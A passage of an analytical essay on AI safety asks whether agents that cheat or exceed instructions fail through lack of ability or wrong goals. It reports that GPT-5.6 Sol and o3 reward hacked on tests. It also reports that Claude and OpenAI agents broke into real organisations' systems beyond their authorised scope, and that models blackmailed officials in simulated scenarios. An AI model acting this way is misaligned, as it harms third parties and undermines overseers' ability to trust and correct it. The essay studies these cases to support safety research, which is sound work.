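| The model did not register the harm | The harm signal is missing or faint | Safety training on more requests of that kind, or a more capable model |
| The harm signal had no effect on the answer | The signal is clear, and strengthening it changes nothing | Training that ties refusal to the signal, or a separate check that reads the signal |
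| Helpfulness outweighed the harm | The signal is clear, and strengthening it leads to refusal | Ratings or rewards that give harm more weight |

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) says that a model that fails to recognise harm needs the opposite remedy from one that recognises it but disregards it, and that refusal rates can't distinguish the two failures. Its attempt to distinguish them with a probe did not meet the paper's standards, and it reports the attempt as a defect.

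The method of Chua and colleagues assumes that models recognise harm but fail to act on it. They train a model so that harmful requests produce both a strong harm signal and a strong refusal signal, and harmless requests produce neither. On harmful requests, the training penalises the model by

max(0, m − harm signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal),

where m is the strength that each signal should reach. The method cut the success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards to less than a quarter of its previous level in two models, and over-refusal fell below that of the original models.

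This success doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because the training also strengthens the harm signal and would therefore improve a model that had failed to register harm. The method also trains the model directly on the text of refusals, so some of the gain may be unrelated to either signal.

Aziz and colleagues' remedy is more informative because it doesn't change the model's weights. They train a small classifier on activations from the common languages and adjust its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. As the model writes its answer, the method strengthens the harm signal if the classifier labels the request harmful and removes the signal otherwise. In the rarest languages, this raised the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests to 54.5 points, compared with 33.6 and 6.8 for two existing methods given the same data. For Qwen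 and Gemma, calibration on the common languages alone also helped.

A fix that small suggests that the model already had the information about harm but underused it. The results don't show whether the harm signal was too weak or the threshold too high, and Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that models may need new training in languages where the signal separates harmful from harmless requests poorly.

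None of these experiments examined InstructGPT. Given what OpenAI told its raters, the explanation that fits it best may be that helpfulness outweighed harm. One could test that explanation in a current model with requests that are equally harmful but differ in how useful an answer would be. If the model weighs harm against helpfulness, it should refuse more often when an answer would be less useful. If it refuses equally often however useful the answer would be, it is probably following a rule about the kind of request or failing to recognise the harm at all.

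## When an AI agent cheats or exceeds its instructions, is that a failure of ability or of goal?

An AI agent is a language model whose developers have given it tools to run programs, edit files and connect to other computers, so it can act for itself, whereas a chatbot that explains how to steal from a shop leaves the stealing to someone else. Smith and colleagues suggested studying such agents because their actions might contradict their statements. Testers have since found agents that break a rule and admit it when asked. They have also found agents that broke into real companies' computers, in some cases believing that the companies were imaginary.

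### One model, three scores

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for developers and the public, tried in June to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is. It used a measure called the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of 11 hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 11 hours, however long the model itself takes. Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

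GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the rule takes the task to be |
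|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Solve the problem by permitted means |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The same, but a cheating run is no evidence either way |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Produce a result that the scorer accepts |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four cheating runs are discarded (three out of six) and 70% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the rule, tasks of that length are beyond the model's 50% time horizon, exactly at it or well within it, even though everyone agrees on what happened in each run.

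Each rule also makes an assumption about ability. The usual rule, counting cheating as failure, treats the model as unable to solve the task honestly. The model may have been able to, so this rule can record a goal failure as a lack of ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving a problem when it only got round the scorer. Discarding the runs makes the estimate too high if models cheat mainly on tasks they can't otherwise do, because the remaining tasks are easier. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

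Each interval assumes one rule, so neither reflects the doubt about which rule is right. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. Repeating the tasks with the loopholes closed would more directly measure what the model can do without cheating, though it wouldn't explain why the model cheated when it could. METR believes that the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the task description may influence the behaviour as well as the verdict on it.

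### Asking a model whether it cheated

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses why models cheat by reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. METR grants that a lack of ability could explain older cases. For instance, an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners did not know how people meant the game to be played. METR thinks this explanation no longer works for language models, which can describe what their users want and still do something else.

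Its main example is o3, an earlier OpenAI model. After o3 had planned to cheat on a task that asked for a fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating did match. The ten denials are more informative because o3 didn't just say "no" whenever someone questioned it. The other answers also suggest that some of its cheating came from misunderstanding the task. METR mentions that a model might see a task as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

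A "no" after the event shows that o3 could judge the plan when asked, but not that this judgement played any part when o3 made the plan. A driver may be able to state the speed limit when a police officer asks without having thought about it while driving.

METR's second experiment bears on this gap because the researchers told o3 the limit beforehand. They tried four additions to the instructions for one task and ran the model 20 times with each. Asking it to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the figures. o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions and in 19 of 20 when told to use only methods that the designer probably intended, a difference that could easily be chance. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists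 with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though METR says the model could probably tell that the situation was contrived.

Ignorance of the limit is therefore a poor explanation for o3's cheating on that task. Lack of ability could still have contributed, if o3 cheated because it couldn't write a fast enough program honestly. But an agent that accepted the limit could have submitted a slow program. METR paid people to do the same tasks, with more money for higher scores, and they almost never cheated in this way, although a few started their clocks late.

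Under Langosco's definition, even a clear case of this kind may not be goal misgeneralization. METR suspects that models learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating. If so, o3 learned to do what the reward function scored, and the fault was in the reward function.

Two of METR's cases are hard to classify. One task allowed only a small set of programming operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten the rule or broke it because training had rewarded doing so, so it left the task out of its count. Reminding the models of the rule late in the run might distinguish the two explanations, since a reminder would help a model that had forgotten. In the other case, agents often assumed that the answers to a programming contest were stored where they could read them, and wrote code to do so, but no answers were there. METR counted this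 as reward hacking, while noting that it might not be cheating. These agents were wrong about the answers being there, but they would have cheated if they had been right.

### Told that nothing was real

The contest agents' false belief was harmless, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a false belief that had victims. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In these tests, a model has to find secret information by breaking into a machine on a fictional network. The instructions said that the network was a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where the model could search. But the models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the environment.

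Anthropic says the models acted on a false belief, and it saw no evidence that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. But the three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked the same company in four runs. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company's systems were real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

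Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and the software ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model had written that if this were the real internet, publishing the software would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026 and it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the sites' security, and it never reconsidered that conclusion.

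The third, an unreleased research model, broke into a company's application that it believed was simulated. It later noticed that the machine had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped without being told to.

The false-belief explanation fits the research model best, because its conduct changed when its belief did, though Anthropic says it still went further than it should have. For Opus 4.7, the explanation covers how the attacks began but not why they continued. Anthropic writes that models which recognised a system as real carried on because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but it reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. In those two, the model recognised that the company existed but assumed, conveniently and without checking, that it had agreed to be attacked.

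Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. It falsely believed that the setting was not real, but it reached that belief on weak evidence, just after noticing that its next step would be forbidden in a real one. It may be bad at judging whether a setting is real, or its pursuit of the secret may have made it too ready to believe that nothing was at stake. One test would be to give the model equally weak evidence for a conclusion that gets in its way, such as a hint that a permitted target is off limits. A model that is merely bad at weighing evidence should be misled in both directions. If it accepts weak evidence only when that lets it continue, its goal is shaping its beliefs.

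The company calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the milder diagnosis and the one it has an interest in. But it concedes that the line between the two isn't perfectly sharp, and that Mythos 5 was wrong to go as far as it did, whatever it believed. It also warns against reading much into a comparison of three models in three different situations.

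### Attacking a company that was out of bounds

Agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, earlier the same month. OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' reasoning, and they report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each must break into a given program through one specified weakness. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

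About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Few doubted that the attack was outside their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the 10 to 30 records that the researchers checked for this, no agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task. The agents also wrote about Hugging Face as a real company, and one described what it had found as a "real HF security breach".

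These agents did have one important false belief. They had worked out how to calculate the secret answer without breaking into anything, but they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Had the agents known this, they could have submitted the answer and passed. They would still have cheated, but most would have lost their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. The false belief explains why their cheating led them to Hugging Face, but not why they were willing to cheat.

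The agents did respect some limits. One refused to take part, and another kept attacking but avoided deleting or restarting anything. A third proposed to the other agents that it email a researcher to ask for access to data, but dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be manipulating a person. Agents often obeyed prohibitions from other agents while ignoring the one in their instructions. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents may have mistaken one another's requests for instructions, and that OpenAI had trained them to cooperate in some situations. That would make part of the failure a mistake about who was in charge, though the agent that wrote about what the user authorised plainly did not make that mistake.

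There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the attackers were copies of that model. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was analyzing, which may make the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

### Mistaken about the situation or indifferent to the limit

| Agent | What the instructions said | What it took its target to be | What it did then | Reading that fits better |
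|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research model | A simulation, no internet | Simulated, then real | Stopped | Mistaken |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Simulated, after considering that it might be real | Continued | Mistaken, on weak evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | Real in the end, and in two runs part of the exercise | Continued | Mistaken at first, then indifferent or mistaken about permission |
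| Most of OpenAI's attacking agents | Use only the specified weakness | Real and out of scope | Continued | Indifferent to the user's limit |

Telling an agent the truth should change its behavior if it was mistaken but not if it was indifferent, as with the assistant who bought apples. The research model in effect corrected itself, while OpenAI's agents already had all the relevant information about the limit. Google DeepMind distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by whether a system knowingly causes harm, which would separate these two cases in the same way.

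A 2026 scheme from Anthropic fits these cases less well. It distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions. The Claude models were carrying out a harmless request in the wrong place. OpenAI's agents broke their instructions, but mostly to pass the test they had been given, which is hardly a motivation of their own.

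### When a model says that it is being tested

A 2025 experiment suggests that models do not behave worse when they believe a setting is simulated. Anthropic gave models from several developers harmless business goals in fictional companies, then confronted them with being replaced or with a change in the company's direction. Some blackmailed officials or leaked secrets, often against direct orders. In one version, Claude had to state whether it thought the situation was a test or real before it acted. It misbehaved less when it said it was being tested. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Claude Opus 4 misbehaved 6.5% of the time when it said this and 55% of the time when it said the situation was real.

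The two findings are compatible if the model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. In a hacking exercise, the assignment is to break into a simulated machine, so a model that believes the machine is simulated would see the attack as allowed. In the office scenario, a model that suspects a test has reason to think that its conduct is being examined and that blackmail would count against it.

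The office result is hard to explain as a lack of ability. The same model nearly always held back when it said it was being tested, so it could recognise the misconduct and refrain from it. But the runs were grouped by what the model said, and something else in its reasoning, such as how seriously it took the threat of replacement, might have made it both more likely to call the situation real and more likely to misbehave. What it said may also differ from what it believed, as with Gemini's claim to be Qwen. thezvi quotes a commenter's test suggesting that the models' efforts to preserve themselves depended on a single line in their instructions. If so, some of the misconduct may have been an overzealous reading of the task.

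A better experiment would assign the belief at random, giving the model convincing evidence that the situation is real in half of the runs and that it is a test in the other half. If misconduct were still more common when the evidence indicated a real situation, we could safely say that the belief caused the difference.

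## Can the danger be described without choosing between goal and capability?

Someone may have to decide what to do about a failing agent before anyone can test its beliefs. Several researchers have therefore tried to describe the danger in terms that both sides of the dispute can accept.

Shah and colleagues first describe training without mentioning goals or abilities, and bring in goals later. Training selects one network from a large family by its score on the training data. Two networks in the family may score equally well there and behave differently in a new situation. Which one training produces depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the starting weights. This description covers an agent that gets stuck as well as one that does damage, so it doesn't pick out the dangerous failures.

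### Acceptable behaviour in every situation

In their note on terminology, Koch and Langosco compared two ways to divide the problem of making AI safe. In the objective-focused approach, designers look for a goal that would be right in every situation, then try to make sure the system adopts it. In the generalization-focused approach, which they credited to Rohin Shah, designers consider whether training rewards the right behaviour in the training situations and whether the system still behaves acceptably in new ones. Shah called these aims strong performance in normal situations and acceptable behaviour in all situations.

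Koch and Langosco thought the second approach suited the practical task better. Designers can check how a system behaves in training, but the score a reward would give in other situations doesn't affect the network that training produces. The approach also covers a system that has no goal, only a mixture of habits that worked in training but competently cause damage elsewhere.

"Acceptable" is a weaker standard than "strong". Suppose we call an agent's behaviour acceptable if it scores no worse than an agent that does nothing. The CoinRun agent passes, because running past the coin and standing still both earn 0. The sphere-visiting agent also passes when its view is upside down, but it fails when it follows the anti-expert, because it repeatedly loses points by visiting the wrong spheres. Shah and colleagues class both the CoinRun run and the anti-expert run as goal misgeneralization, so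 this test separates two failures that their definition groups together. Other systems would need a different baseline, since doing nothing may be the worst option for a system that runs a power grid.

The approach also needs a boundary between training and new situations. A commenter asked how it would classify a model that hacked the computer it was training on and did damage over the internet before training had finished. Shah and colleagues had a similar problem with their tree-chopping agent, which never stops learning and can't restart its world. They count everything the agent has experienced so far as training. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most copies of its world, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. In a version where trees couldn't grow back from nothing, the agent drove them extinct. One observer might say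 that it wanted too much wood, and another that it hadn't learned how forests regrow, but both can agree on when the damage began and whether anyone could undo it.

Koch and Langosco did not give up talk of goals altogether, since they kept their spectrum from incapable to misdirected failures.

### Benign and malign failures

Paul Christiano divided failures into benign and malign ones. *2-D Robustness* matches the benign kind to its own case of a system that simply breaks, and the malign kind to its case of a system that competently achieves something else. The words suggest a classification by harm, which observers could apply without knowing the system's goal.

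Christiano uses a narrower criterion. In a passage quoted in *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of reading notes, he counts a failure as malign only if the model uses its intelligence to cause harm. A system that blacks out a city because it misread a meter does great harm, but not by using its intelligence to cause it. Observers who apply the criterion must therefore still judge whether the system's abilities were working towards the bad result.

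He drew the distinction because he thought testers were more likely to find malign failures, since a model can act intelligently only in ways its training has exercised. He also suggested that a model that would fail malignly under some conditions must, in some sense, be testing for those conditions during training. That seems right for an agent that behaves well until it sees a sign of deployment, since it has to keep looking for the sign. It doesn't fit the CoinRun agent, which used well-practised skills to run past the coin but had no need to check in training whether the coin had moved. The writer of the notes also wondered whether to believe the claim.

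### Misaligned in effect

Shah and colleagues require only that a model's behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that the model represent that goal. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview that "goal misgeneralization" was perhaps more of a shorthand. The system might have learned a wrong goal or just be following a wrong rule of thumb.

Hadshar (2023) quotes that interview in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* and considers a stronger claim. Hadshar found the evidence for goal misgeneralization speculative, partly because the known examples showed only behaviour. Hadshar suggests one possible response is that the difference between apparent and "actual" goal misgeneralization doesn't matter, because a sufficiently capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is functionally misaligned, whatever it represents internally.

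This makes it unnecessary to settle whether the system has an inner goal, which helps anyone deciding whether to switch it off. But observers still have to agree that the behaviour looks like a wrong goal rather than a lack of ability. Hadshar points out that the two often occur together. A classifier that has learned to predict cancer from rulers in photographs is good at using the rulers, and is therefore bad at predicting cancer. Hadshar adds that developers are unlikely to release systems whose wrong goals make them visibly incompetent. If so, the most important cases are those where the system still seems to work.

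### Consistent and erratic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a measure that mentions neither goals nor abilities. They put the same question to the same model many times and split its error into two parts. Bias reflects how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance reflects how much its answers scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance

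They call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary randomly around the right one. They link a high share of bias with consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and a high share of variance with something more like an industrial accident.

An invented example shows how the split works. Four agents each play a CoinRun level ten times, with the coin in the middle. A run can end at the coin, at the end wall or in a pit. We write each result as three numbers, with a 1 for what happened and 0 for the rest, so the target, ending at the coin, is (1, 0, 0). The Brier score, one of the measures Hägele and colleagues use, adds up the squared differences between a result and the target.

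| Agent | Results of ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to reach the end | Wall 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wants the coin but can't detect it there | Wall 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Erratic | Coin 5, wall 3, pit 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Usually succeeds | Coin 8, pit 2 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The erratic agent's average result is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Bias² is the squared distance from this average to the target, 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. An outcome that occurs in a proportion p of runs has variance p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.62.

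The first two agents get identical scores, although one has a wrong goal and the other a defect of perception. Both errors count as bias because both are consistent. The last agent fails least often, but variance makes up a larger share of its error than of the other agents' errors, because the share depends on the kind of error and not the amount.

If the designers had instead wanted the agents to reach the wall, the first two agents would make no error, and the erratic agent's bias² would rise to 0.78, but its variance would still be 0.62. People who disagree about the task can therefore agree about the variance but not about the bias. Hägele and colleagues likewise say that bias exists only relative to a target. When they asked models open-ended questions about topics such as being shut down, they measured only how much the answers varied. But even variance depends on which outcomes count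 as the same. If we treat the wall and the pit as one outcome, "no coin", the erratic agent's variance falls to 0.5.

### What the measurements show

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, which they describe as frontier reasoning models as of summer 2025. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. The questions included multiple-choice science questions and 500 programming tasks with automatic checks. Their firmest finding is that the share of error from variance grows as models reason for longer or take more actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The share was clearly higher in the longer attempts, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

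Model size had no such uniform effect. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion weights, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They infer that a network learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably.

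That experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds. The networks always chose their most likely next move, so a network started twice from the same point would repeat its mistake. The variance comes from differences between 4,096 starting points. A repeatable fault therefore counts as erratic if it leads to different places from different starts.

RobertM, a blogger, made a more general objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). He argued that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a propensity, and that the small networks in this experiment were plainly not misaligned. The paper's senior author, Sohl-Dickstein, replied that the distinction confused him, since a lack of ability can cause a propensity, and asked whether RobertM meant "intention". The measure can't settle this disagreement because it gives the first two agents in the table the same score.

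RobertM also imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein thought this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal the model pursued would differ between runs. A commenter who defended the research argued that a capable system with a wrong goal should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent does, so inconsistent errors are some evidence against that kind of danger.

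But a system with a steady aim may have reason to vary its behaviour. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. Suppose a model hides what it knows by picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question. Its bias² is 4/3 and its variance is 2/3, so a third of its error counts as erratic, though its aim never changes. Sohl-Dickstein holds that a deceptive schemer, a system that hides a wrong goal, would show up as bias because it consistently achieves an outcome its designers don't want. RobertM, replying to the commenter who defended the research, wrote that such a system would seem friendly while researchers were measuring it. This can also happen without deceit. On its training levels, the CoinRun agent reached the coin just as a coin-seeker would.

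The link between reasoning length and variance may come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long chain of reasoning can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can. One of the hot mess paper's authors conceded in the comments on RobertM's post that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Hägele and colleagues' revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

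### What neutral wording gives up

With neutral descriptions, observers can agree on more and measure more, but predict less. From the scores of the first agent in the table, we can predict that an eleventh run on the same level will end at the wall, but not what the agent will do if we make the wall permeable. We can predict that from the description "it moves right", and from most useful descriptions of an agent's goal.

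Separating bias from variance helps identify the errors that averaging can reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging four answers would remove three quarters of the variance. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

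For consistent errors, the split doesn't help engineers decide whether to teach the agent to detect the coin or to reward it for going there. Erratic errors may need more than one remedy too. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure lumps together at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

Hägele and colleagues propose dividing bias further, into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the designers intended. This would help to assign responsibility, because it separates a system that failed to learn a good reward from a badly chosen reward. They didn't measure the two parts separately because they believe badly chosen rewards were not a serious problem in their own tasks.

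A neutral description of the 2026 break-ins is enough to establish that AI agents entered other organisations' systems and that their developers should answer for it. A dog's owner may likewise owe compensation for a bite, whether the dog was hostile or frightened. But a neutral description doesn't show which of a developer's decisions was at fault. Anthropic's models were told that the network was simulated, so much of the blame falls on the set-up of the test. OpenAI's agents had the correct limits and ignored them, which suggests a fault in how OpenAI trained them.

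### Do "competent" and "unintended" bring the task back?

Shah and colleagues chose examples in which the model behaves badly in the new setting but still shows clear capabilities. Calling the behavior bad requires stating what the designers wanted. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the same requirement for his measure, saying that a rock has no error-incoherence until someone gives it a training objective.

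Calling the run past the coin "unintended" brings back only part of the task description, though, namely the result the designers wanted. People who disagree about whether finding the coin is one of the required skills can still agree that the run was unintended. Someone who thinks the task was to finish the level will not agree, and has to settle that question with the designers.

"Competent" is a harder word to use, because whether an agent is competent does depend on which skills the task includes. An observer could avoid the word by reporting how reliably the bad outcome occurs and whether it still occurs when people try to prevent it. Operators need both facts to judge the danger. Reporting the second fact comes close to attributing a goal, since an agent that finds a new route to the same outcome whenever someone blocks the old one is adapting as Kenton and colleagues' mouse does when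 the ice changes.
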